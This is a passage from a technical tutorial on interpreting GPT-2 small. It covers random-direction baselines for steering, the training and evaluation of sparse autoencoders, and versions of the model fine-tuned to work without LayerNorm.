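If one component holds 10% of the variance and the rest share the remainder equally, the cosine similarity between random directions drawn from this distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.105. A cosine of 0.15 is then only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, and any large collection of directions would contain thousands of random pairs that exceed it.

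A better baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the real activations:

1. Collect activations from the layer of interest on ordinary text, leave out position 0, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Draw pairs of random vectors from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Subtract one vector of each pair from the other, which cancels the mean, and scale the result to the length of the direction under test.
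4. Apply the same correction and the same measurement to these directions as to the real one, and report where the real one falls among them.

Including position 0 in the first step would make the "matched" directions point almost entirely along coordinate 447. If an outlier coordinate also dominates $\Sigma$ at ordinary tokens, it is worth repeating the comparison with that coordinate set to zero in both the real and random directions.

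### How sensitive GPT-2 small is to different directions

The choice of baseline also affects experiments that push an activation in some direction and measure how the output changes. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of increasing length, up to 101, to GPT-2 small's residual stream just before layer 6. They did this on about two million tokens of web text and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. Two real activations at that point are on average 81.6 apart.

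They compared five kinds of direction. In the table, $x$ is the activation being changed, $a$ stands for other real activations, and $r$ stands for random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

| Direction | Average effect on the output |
|---|---|
| isotropic random | smallest |
| $r_1 - r_2$ | clearly larger than isotropic |
| $a_1 - a_2$ | nearly the same as $r_1 - r_2$ |
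| $r - x$ | larger than $r_1 - r_2$ |
| $a - x$ | larger than $r - x$ |

Anisotropy causes the gap between the first two rows. An isotropic vector of length 20 changes each coordinate by only about 0.7 and puts most of its length into directions where real activations hardly vary. GPT-2 small responds less to changes in those directions.

The bottom two rows contain a different error. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ towards a target $r$ gives $(1-t)x + t\,r$. This removes a fraction $t$ of the original activation, so the experiment partly ablates $x$. An earlier experiment used such directions and found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to moves towards real activations than towards random ones. The difference nearly vanished when $x$ was not subtracted from the target, which suggests that most of it came from partly ablating $x$.

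Conclusions about SAE features can depend on the baseline. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the output directions of features that were not active in the text. All the SAEs they tested beat isotropic random directions, which on its own would suggest that SAEs find directions that matter to the model's computation. Against $r_1 - r_2$ the results were mixed, and some SAEs did worse than this baseline. SAEs that use fewer features per token had directions with stronger effects. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions did no better than ordinary ones, though one might expect them to find the most influential directions. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that some of these directions are closer to isotropic, which would weaken their effects for the same reason that isotropic random directions have weak effects. The choice between these baselines also matters when judging an SAE's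 reconstruction errors.

A normal distribution with matched covariance is a fairer comparison than an isotropic one, but it doesn't reproduce everything about real activations. Moving away from a real activation hardly changes the model's output at first, then changes it faster, a pattern known as an activation plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations with realistic statistics from SAE features and found no such plateaus around them.

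Because of the plateau, testing a steering vector at one length is not enough. A vector of length 20 before layer 6 covers a quarter of the typical distance between two activations and may do almost nothing, while the same vector at length 60 has a large effect. An analyst should plot the effect over a range of lengths, with the matched random directions on the same axes. Many steering vectors are the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. For these, another useful control is to shuffle the prompts between the groups, recompute the difference and rescale it to the original length, because this uses real activations from the same texts.

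Lee and Heimersheim's results are averages, mostly from one layer, and Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear for individual tokens. KL divergence also counts every change in the output equally, so a steering vector for a name could produce a large divergence by making the model output nonsense. A test of whether a direction stands for " Mary" should compare its effect on the logit difference between " Mary" and " John" with the effect of the random directions, and also report the KL divergence to show how much else changed.

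## Training and judging sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small

Many of the directions researchers test in GPT-2 small come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns its dictionary by reconstructing activations, so whatever dominates the activations also shapes the dictionary. In GPT-2 small, that includes the first token, the position vectors and the outlier coordinates.

To rebuild an activation $x$ as $\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$, a standard SAE computes the coefficients

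$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient $f_j$ is negative. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity over accuracy. A TopK SAE has no penalty term and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. L0 is the average number of nonzero coefficients per token.

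### Three released sets

Analysts rarely need to train SAEs for this model, because several groups have published theirs. For example, Bloom (2024) released one SAE per layer with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, published another set with *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, and Kissane and colleagues (2024) covered the attention layers in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*.

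| | Bloom | Gao and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | residual stream entering each layer | residual stream after layer 8, in the main experiments | averaged value vectors of each layer's 12 heads |
| Latents | 24,576 | several sizes, including 2,048 and 131,072 | 24,576 |
| Sparsity | penalty | TopK | penalty |
| Training context | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |

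Bloom trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Bloom judged the SAEs by replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, one layer at a time, and measuring the model's loss, which is about 3.3 without replacement.

| Input to layer | Variance explained | L0 | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 |
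| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 |

The loss increase of 0.27 at layer 11 is larger than it looks. One reader of Bloom's post compared an increase of 0.3 to the difference in loss between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters, although the Pythia losses come from different text and a different tokenizer.

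### Whether to train on position 0

The activation at position 0 can account for most of the squared norm in a short sequence, so if it is included, much of an SAE's training may go toward reconstructing that one vector. Excluding it loses little information, because the vector is constant when every sequence starts with the end-of-text token and otherwise varies only slightly with the first word.

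Bloom's description of the training mentions no such exclusion. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) found that the latents of Bloom's last-layer SAE had a higher average activation at the first token than elsewhere. Bloom's loss does reduce the first token's influence on training. According to a line of the code that a reader quoted, it divides each token's squared error by the length of the centred activation. If the first token's activation is 30 times as long as an ordinary one and has the same percentage error, it counts 30 times as much instead of 900 times.

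An SAE trained without position 0 will reconstruct the activations there poorly. An analyst who inserts such an SAE's reconstructions into the model should therefore keep the original activation at position 0, because a poor reconstruction there could disturb the attention sink for every later token.

### Centring and scaling the inputs

The bias $b$ removes the average activation over many tokens before encoding and adds it back afterwards. Bloom started $b$ at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A distant activation affects this point no more than a nearby one, so the first token's distant activations hardly move it, whereas they shift the mean towards coordinate 447. Bloom thought this starting point helped to avoid uninterpretable latents that fire all the time, but noted that the mean might work as well. In some of the trained SAEs,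 the final bias was closer to the geometric median of about 250,000 activations than to their mean.

The second is the mean of the 768 coordinates within one activation. Gao and colleagues subtracted it and then scaled each activation to length 1. Subtracting it is harmless because every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small does the same. Their full preprocessing is in fact LayerNorm without its learned scale and bias, up to a constant:

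$$\frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf 1}{\lVert x-\mu(x)\mathbf 1\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}}\cdot\frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf 1}{\sigma(x)}$$

The equation ignores the tiny constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance. This scaling gives the first token about the same weight in the loss as any other token and removes the effect of larger norms in late layers. But the outlier coordinates keep their share of each vector, because scaling a vector doesn't change the proportions within it.

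*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* adopts this scaling to reduce the effect of the first token and reports much lower losses than with the penalty-based SAE. It also switches to TopK, so the scaling may have contributed little to the improvement.

Activation scale also affects sparsity. If every activation doubles in length, the squared error quadruples but the penalty doubles, so a fixed $\lambda$ encourages sparsity less in later layers, where activations are longer. Bloom suggested that this is why L0 rises with depth. But if the code divides the squared error by the activation's length, both terms double, so their balance doesn't change. The rise in L0 would then need another cause, such as later activations containing more features.

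### Before or after LayerNorm

Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before LayerNorm. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists this hook point as "hook_resid_pre" on each SAE's configuration page. An analyst can add or subtract these latents directly in the residual stream, and can split a latent's input into contributions from earlier heads and MLPs, whose outputs add up before LayerNorm. But because LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, a coefficient of 5 has less effect on the next block at a token with a large norm than at one with a small norm.

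Gao and colleagues' scaling removes differences in norm, so their coefficients are closer to what the next block receives. The analyst has to store each activation's norm and multiply the reconstruction by it before putting the result back into the model. Dividing a latent's input among components also requires freezing that norm, for the same reason that direct logit attribution freezes the final LayerNorm.

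Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on attention head outputs instead of the residual stream. Each input joins the attention-weighted sums of value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, from all 12 heads of a layer into one vector of 768 numbers. In the middle layers, the first token's value vectors are short, so position 0 should not dominate the squared error as it does in the residual stream. At later positions, heads that attend mostly to the first token give the SAE small inputs that vary little.

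These SAEs often recovered more than 80% of the loss relative to zero ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Scores of this kind are not comparable between activation types. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss from 3.3 to 10, an SAE with a loss of 3.57 recovers 96%. If zeroing one attention layer raises the loss only to 3.5, an SAE that recovers 80% has a loss of 3.34, which is much better despite the lower score. Gao and colleagues make the same objection using their largest SAE trained on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

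### Context length

Another researcher tried to reproduce Bloom's figures and got far higher losses because they tested on longer prompts. Bloom had trained and tested on prompts of 128 tokens, and the figures agreed once both used that length.

*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) explains the failure using the input to layer 0. An SAE trained on sequences of 128 tokens isn't trained on the position vectors from 128 onwards, so it has no latents to reconstruct them and hasn't learned to stop them from activating its existing latents. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on the fragment "leep" late in a long text. Beyond position 127, the reconstruction error is worse than that of a random vector with a similar norm.

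A dictionary for Pythia-70M, also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, didn't break down in this way. Pythia's rotary embeddings probably help, but the dictionary's training sequences varied in length, which may also explain some of the difference.

Prompts for Bloom's SAEs are safest within the first 128 positions. The corresponding limit for the SAEs of Gao and colleagues is 64, although Chughtai and Lau didn't test those. A shift test that moves a prompt by 200 positions would mostly measure the SAE's failure on unfamiliar position vectors. Anyone training a new SAE for longer text should sample activations from the whole context. Chughtai and Lau think fine-tuning an existing SAE on a small amount of longer text might be enough, but they haven't tried it.

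### Latents that encode position

Even within the training range, some latents respond to where a token is and ignore what it is. Chughtai and Lau looked for them in Bloom's SAE for the input to layer 0, where they could compute every combination of token and position instead of sampling text. They gave each latent a position score:

$$p_j=\max_t\ \underset{\text{tokens}}{\text{mean}}\ f_j(\text{token},t)$$

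This is the latent's average activation over the vocabulary, at the position $t$ where that average is highest. Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents scored highly. Before the ReLU, their values roughly follow a sine wave along the context, as expected from a helix. Only one crest of each wave rises above zero within the 128 positions, so each latent is active over a single range. The first few positions have their own latents, sometimes several each, while later positions share them. This matches the wider spacing of the early position vectors, because nearly identical neighbouring vectors can share a latent.

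To recognise such a latent, plot its mean activation against position over many different texts, along with the spread at each position. A position latent makes a bump in the same place whatever the text, with little spread. A latent for content is roughly flat on average and varies widely between tokens. The share of its variance that position explains summarises the plot in one number:

$$\eta_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb E[f_j\mid t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f_j)}$$

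A value near 1 means that the latent encodes only position, and a value near 0 means that position hardly affects its average activation. Latents in between are hard to classify because they may combine position with content. This measure also exposes misleadingly high position scores, which occur when a latent fires strongly on most tokens even if position doesn't affect it.

In ordinary text, a latent for headlines will peak early, just like a latent for early positions, because headlines come first. Moving the same text to a different position distinguishes the two.

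After layer 0, attention mixes position with content, so the separation that Chughtai and Lau found may not hold. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* averaged over all latents in each layer instead of searching for individual ones. The averages oscillated along the context, with about two cycles in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3. Zeroing or shuffling the position vectors removed the pattern but also harmed the model's predictions, so these tests don't isolate position perfectly. The SAEs had also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so part of the oscillation may come from their failure on later position vectors. The post suggests that position latents in the early layers cause the doubled frequency, but calls this speculative.

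Automatic labels are a poor substitute for the plot because they can be ambiguous. Neuronpedia labels one layer 9 latent from Kissane and colleagues' set as "tokens indicating position or location within a context", which could mean a place in the sequence or words that describe a location.

### Do reconstruction errors do unusual damage?

An SAE always leaves out part of the activation, and Gurnee (2024) found in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* that the model makes substantial use of that part. Gurnee ran Bloom's SAEs on 2 million tokens, in sequences of 128. For each activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, Gurnee drew a random point at the same distance from $x$ as $\hat x$. Gurnee then put either the reconstructions or the random points into the model and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

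The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For attention SAEs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but this doesn't explain the difference. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, and stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the result slightly worse, so the direction of the error must matter.

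Neither the accumulation of errors across positions nor the first token can fully explain the gap. When Gurnee tested a single replacement at position 32, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point at that token. Gurnee also compared the reconstruction of a single activation before layer 6 with 500 random points. Some reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, while others were far worse.

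One reader argued that this might be a good sign. A random error spreads over all directions and changes each feature too little to have much effect on later layers. If an SAE has found the model's real features, its errors will fall on a few of them and do more harm. Gurnee thought the argument plausible, but replied that the reconstructions would then be consistently bad, and in the experiment they weren't.

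Gurnee had also listed a simpler possibility, that the random points were a poor baseline because activations are anisotropic. Lee and Heimersheim tested this by replacing the isotropic errors with covariance-matched ones of the same length. The gap generally shrank, and before layer 6 it nearly disappeared for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they did not determine why. They conclude that the SAE errors are no longer pathologically large.

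This counters the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that the SAEs keep everything the model uses. If they did, their errors would do less damage than matched random ones. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions come closer to meeting that standard. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of such SAEs to various lengths, the effect on the output stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply.

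The errors also have structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear map from the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly as smaller ones do, so a bigger dictionary alone may not help. A circuit built only from SAE latents can therefore leave out structured information, so the analyst should keep the error $x-\hat x$ in the circuit as a separate component.

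### Latents that fire on many tokens

The sparsity penalty should produce latents that rarely fire, but most SAEs also have some that fire on a large fraction of tokens. Bloom regarded these dense latents as a sign of poor training. They seemed uninterpretable, yet they improved reconstruction so much that they made an SAE's statistics deceptively good.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Using an SAE for layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, and longer training didn't make dense latents go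 away.

The cause is therefore in the activations, but the individual latents can still be artefacts of how the SAE divides up that subspace. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues scored this as

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\ \cos\big(w_i,w_j\big)\,\cos\big(d_i,d_j\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ reads and $d_i$ the direction it writes. When two latents are opposites, both cosines are near −1 and the score is near 1. Dense latents also scored highly in an SAE that they trained on layer 11 of GPT-2 small.

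The pairs arise because coefficients can't be negative. Take a coordinate that is 30 above its mean at half the tokens and 30 below at the rest, as an outlier coordinate might be. One latent can add 30 but can't subtract it, so the SAE needs a second latent for the other half, and each fires on 50% of tokens. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves a one-dimensional version of this problem exactly. The best SAE uses one latent if the quantity is usually zero and two opposite latents otherwise. The pairs disappear if the activation function allows negative coefficients. An analyst should therefore treat such a pair as one signed quantity rather than two separate concepts.

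Interpreting that quantity is harder. In Gemma 2 2B, some dense latents track the distance from the start of the text, a paragraph or a sentence. One pair mostly reconstructs the first principal component. Others lie in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, and removing one such pair lowered the entropy of the output. Freezing the normalisation scale made that effect much smaller, as it does for GPT-2 small's entropy neurons. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Because dense latents are so often active together, the SAE can also reconstruct the same subspace from many sets of directions, so the ones it learns may not be the ones the model uses.

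Nobody has made a comparable catalogue for GPT-2 small, but given the model's quirks, an analyst can check a dense latent against position, token frequency, the outlier coordinates and the directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. A latent that fires on nearly every token, and has no partner pointing in the opposite direction, may only be compensating for a badly placed bias $b$. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a group of dense latents that align with the bias.

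Latents that respond to a single vocabulary entry and its variants also need careful interpretation. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 3.5 million latents in five models and found that these are concentrated in layer 0. In GPT-2 small, the character of the latents changes sharply within the early layers. A latent that fires only on " Mary" at the input to layer 0 may be easy to interpret but show only that the embedding table has a row for that token.

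### Checking a claimed feature

Suppose an analyst claims that a latent in a middle layer represents first names, because the texts that activate it most contain many of them. Four tests check for ways that GPT-2 small could make this claim look stronger than it is.

1. **Position shift.** Apply the shift test to the latent's activation, staying within the SAE's training context. Gao and colleagues use a quick version, which adds one padding token at the start and checks whether the activation changes. That catches latents tied to an exact position, but a latent that covers twenty positions could pass, so larger shifts are necessary too.

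2. **First-token exclusion.** Leave out position 0 and any later end-of-text tokens, then recompute how often the latent fires, which texts activate it most and how much variance the SAE explains. If the names in the top examples mostly stood at the start of a prompt, the latent may respond to the first token's large coordinates. The claim should survive with names in the middle of sentences.

3. **Centred similarity.** Subtract the mean activation before comparing the latent's direction with activations on names, and standardize the coordinates if a few of them dominate the cosine. Check also whether a similar latent appears in an SAE trained from another random seed. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, 55% of latents had a match between two seeds with a dictionary of 12,288, and 83% with one of 3,072. Between SAEs trained on OpenWebText and on a set of simple children's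 stories, only 15% matched. These rates may be too high, because several latents could match the same partner.

4. **Causal effect with LayerNorm recomputed.** Remove the latent from the original activation, $x' = x - f_j d_j$, and run the rest of the model normally. Starting from the reconstruction $\hat x$ instead would mix the latent's effect with that of the SAE's error. For an SAE with unit-length inputs, multiply $f_j d_j$ by the length of the centred activation first. Compare the change in the logit difference between two names with the changes that covariance-matched random directions of the same length cause. Then repeat the run with the final LayerNorm frozen. If most of the effect disappears, the latent mainly changes the model's confidence, and calling it a feature for first names would be a mistake even if it fires on nothing else.

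## Using a GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm

Researchers have made versions of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm by fine-tuning the model while replacing each LayerNorm's divisor with a constant. Because the divisor no longer changes, analysts don't have to choose between freezing and recomputing LayerNorm, and a component's frozen attribution equals its direct effect. But fine-tuning also changes the model, so a result found in a fine-tuned version may not hold in the original.

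### Removing one LayerNorm at a time

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim replaced the LayerNorm scale $\sigma(x)$ with an average $\bar\sigma$, measured on 16 prompts:

$$g\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+b \quad\longrightarrow\quad g\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\bar\sigma}+b$$

Software can fold the whole right-hand side into the weights that follow. Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the model, and further training couldn't repair it, so Heimersheim removed them gradually. Each removal raised the loss, sometimes sharply, and fine-tuning on OpenWebText brought it back down.

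Heimersheim first removed the LayerNorms before the MLPs, from layer 0 to layer 11, then those before the queries and keys, then those before the values, and last the final LayerNorm. Heimersheim split each attention block's LayerNorm in two because the value path was more sensitive to a fixed divisor. The final LayerNorm was left until last because removing it early raised the loss much more.

Position 0 needs separate treatment. In the earlier example, its large coordinate of 3,000 became 27.7 after division by its own scale of 108. Dividing by an ordinary token's scale of 3.6 would make it about 830, thirty times too large. The value vector at position 0 would grow by a similar factor, so heads that normally write almost nothing by attending there would write a lot. This may partly explain why the value path is so sensitive. Heimersheim used a second constant for position 0 and, in the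 value path, for end-of-text tokens. The last stage of fine-tuning removed these exceptions.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes. Baroni, Khara and colleagues revised the paper for ICLR as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2026). They found a bug in how the 2024 code handled position 0. Fixing it made most of the process smoother, but removing the exception at the end then almost always ruined the model. Their own procedure uses one constant for all positions. It recalculates the average scale on every batch and freezes it when it removes the LayerNorm.

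For GPT-2 small, the schedule is short:

| Fine-tuning step | LayerNorms removed |
|---|---|
| 20 to 42 | before the MLPs, one every 2 steps |
| 44 to 66 | before the queries and keys, one every 2 steps |
| 68 to 101 | before the values, one every 3 steps |
| 104 | final |
| 105 to 300 | none, further fine-tuning only |

The 300 steps cover about 157 million tokens and take 1.5 GPU-hours. Heimersheim's version used around 500 million tokens.

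### A loss that evens out the scales

A constant divisor works best if the true scale is similar at every token. Baroni and colleagues encourage this with an auxiliary loss, which they add to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\ \underset{\text{all tokens}}{\text{mean}}\ (\sigma_i-\hat\sigma)^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the scale of token $i$ at the final LayerNorm, and $\lambda$ is 0.1 for GPT-2 small. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale in the batch, leaving out position 0 and end-of-text tokens because their scales are unusually large.

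The exclusion applies only to the target. Suppose the scale is 20 at ordinary tokens and 60 at position 0. The target is 20, so position 0 contributes a squared error of $40^2 = 1{,}600$ and the other tokens contribute nothing. Training therefore pushes the scale at position 0 down towards the scale at other tokens. If the target included position 0, ordinary tokens would be penalised too, but in a sequence of 1,024 tokens the target would rise only to 20.04. The exclusion therefore matters more for text with many end-of-text tokens.

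Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, point out a weakness in this loss. Its target is the average of the current batch, so it makes tokens similar to one another but doesn't stop all their scales from drifting together. They fix the target before removal begins. They also remove all the chosen LayerNorms together, by gradually lowering a gate $\alpha$ from 1 to 0:

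$$b+\alpha\, g\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+(1-\alpha)\,c\,\tilde g\odot\big(x-\mu(x)\big)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary LayerNorm, and at $\alpha = 0$ the divisor is gone. The constant $c$ makes the two branches match as closely as possible at the start, and $\tilde g$ is a second learned scale that starts as a copy of $g$.

The overall scale matters because training can lower the loss just by increasing it. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0 and the first is correct, its probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Doubling both logits raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. The final LayerNorm largely prevents this, because scaling up the residual stream barely changes the LayerNorm's output. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final LayerNorm from small models trained on children's stories, and didn't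 fix the scale in some other way, the logits grew rapidly.

### What the removal costs

The table gives the prediction loss of GPT-2 small (lower is better). The control is GPT-2 small after similar fine-tuning with its LayerNorms intact. The 2024 results are from Heimersheim, the 2025 results from Baroni and colleagues, and the 2026 results from Kanavalau and colleagues, who used the 2025 control.

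| Version of GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, original | 3.095 | 2.856 | |
| 2024, control | 2.966 | 2.850 | |
| 2024, LN-free | 3.000 | 2.900 | |
| 2025, original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| 2025, control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| 2025, LN-free | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| 2026, only the final LayerNorm kept | 3.058 | 2.838 | 2.837 |
| 2026, LN-free | 3.069 | 2.833 | 2.842 |

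The 2024 and 2025 LN-free models both do worse than the controls on every dataset. They beat the original on OpenWebText, but that comparison is misleading because they had just trained on that dataset. The 2024 model's loss is 0.034 higher than the control's on OpenWebText and 0.050 higher on the Pile. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model by a fifth would raise the loss by roughly 0.05. On HellaSwag, the LN-free model scored 29.5%, the original 29.6% and the control 30.0%.

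For the 2025 model, the gap to the control is 0.067 on OpenWebText, 0.034 on the Pile and 0.065 on the filtered Pile, which leaves out sequences with tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit. However, the fully LN-free 2026 model of Kanavalau and colleagues has a gap of only 0.030 on the filtered Pile and beats the control on the full Pile, so part of the earlier gap may come from the removal procedure. Kanavalau and colleagues don't report how much these GPT-2 results vary between runs.

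Average losses can also hide rare failures. The LN-free GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130 on the Pile, compared with 2.4 for the original, because of three sequences in a sample of 10,000. In each, a line break followed by a tab, a form feed or another line break triggers losses that later reach hundreds of thousands or more per token. The final LayerNorm would have limited the size of the logits. The average loss of the LN-free GPT-2 small shows no such failure, but prompts containing code with tabs are still a poor choice for that model.

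### First-token norms and attention sinks

With LayerNorm, the norm of the first token in GPT-2 Medium rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500 in every layer. Removing LayerNorm also eliminates the layer 2 jump in GPT-2 small, according to the LessWrong post on *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

With a constant divisor, a vector with a norm of 3,600 would enter every later block at full size, which explains why the jump would have to disappear. The auxiliary loss isn't necessary for this, because the jump also disappeared when Baroni and colleagues trained without it. That loss also acts only at the final LayerNorm, and by then the original model has already cancelled most of the first token's extra norm.

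The attention sink mostly remains after LayerNorm is removed. Baroni and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention, and it fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. They give no figure for the fine-tuned control, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for part of the fall. The paper doesn't name the model, but the post identifies it as GPT-2 Medium.

A strong sink therefore doesn't require an enormous norm. This fits the circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where the first token's key has to align with the query bias. Fine-tuning could preserve that alignment while shrinking the vector that produces it. Repeating their interventions on the LN-free GPT-2 small would test this. In an LN-free model, position 0 should distort averages and principal components less, but attention maps still need the same care.

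### Overconfidence

LN-free models also tend to be overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 after LN removal. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper lists the first value as 0.0019, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows this is a misprint.

The loss of the confidence neurons can explain only about a quarter of the drop in entropy when LayerNorm is removed from GPT-2 Medium. These neurons work by changing the final LayerNorm's divisor, so they have no effect in the LN-free version. Baroni and colleagues found the same three neurons at the top of their ranking in the original model, the control and the LN-free version. In the original, ablating all three lowered entropy by a little over 3%, while removing LayerNorm lowered it by almost 12%.

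In GPT-2 small, by contrast, ablating the control's top three confidence neurons lowered its entropy to that of the LN-free model, about 2.785. The two models' losses still differed by 0.06, close to the whole gap between them on the filtered Pile. Disabling these neurons may explain the LN-free model's lower entropy, but it explains very little of its higher loss.

Fine-tuning also affects confidence. In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm, so ordinary fine-tuning made that model more confident than removing LayerNorm did. The logit growth that Kanavalau and colleagues describe might also contribute, because Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't fix the overall scale. Baroni and colleagues' ICLR slides still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

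### Attribution patching doesn't improve

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, so it is exact only if the output changes linearly. LayerNorm makes the output nonlinear because it divides by a scale that changes with the input. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the score is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length. Patching $(-4, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$ changes the score from −0.8 to 0.8, an increase of 1.6. The gradient at the starting point is $3^2/5^3 = 0.072$, and multiplying it by the change of 8 gives an estimate of only 0.58. With a fixed divisor of 5, the gradient would be 0.2 and the estimate would be exactly 1.6.

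Researchers had therefore expected attribution patching to work better without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts of equal length, using the original GPT-2 small, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free version. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be especially inaccurate, and compared the estimates with the results of activation patching. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's. The difference averaged −0.026 over layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, where a positive value would have meant an improvement.

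Attribution patching's estimates were no better in the LN-free model, so LayerNorm is unlikely to be the main source of the error in this setting. The error probably comes from the softmax in attention and the GELU in the MLPs. When attribution patching disagrees with activation patching in GPT-2 small, freezing LayerNorm is unlikely to fix the problem. It is safer to use the gradient to find candidates and then patch the most important ones directly.

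The experiment doesn't show that LayerNorm causes no error in the original model. Fine-tuning could have made the other nonlinear parts harder to approximate while removing LayerNorm's contribution. Replacing the whole residual stream is also a large change. For small changes, such as patching one weak head, the balance between the sources of error could differ.

### Needed or merely used

Heimersheim proposed an LN-free GPT-2 small for researchers who want to understand some working language model, not necessarily the original GPT-2 small. Its direct effects add up exactly, and a component can no longer influence almost every later one through a shared divisor. The model can also help researchers study self-repair. If ablating a head still has a smaller effect than its attribution suggests, later components must be responding, because the divisor is fixed.

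The argument for applying the fine-tuned model's results to the original GPT-2 is weaker. In its favour, fine-tuning was brief, and Heimersheim notes that other interpretability techniques have transferred between models. Heimersheim also takes the low loss as evidence that freezing LayerNorm during an analysis probably doesn't hide important behaviour. But the original model may have used LayerNorm even though it could learn to work without it. The confidence neurons keep their distinctive weights without LayerNorm but lose their effect, so a component with similar weights in both models doesn't necessarily have the same function in both.

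The papers' wording has changed accordingly. The 2025 version claimed that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR version says only that it is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance in these models. Both versions report a loss increase of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL.

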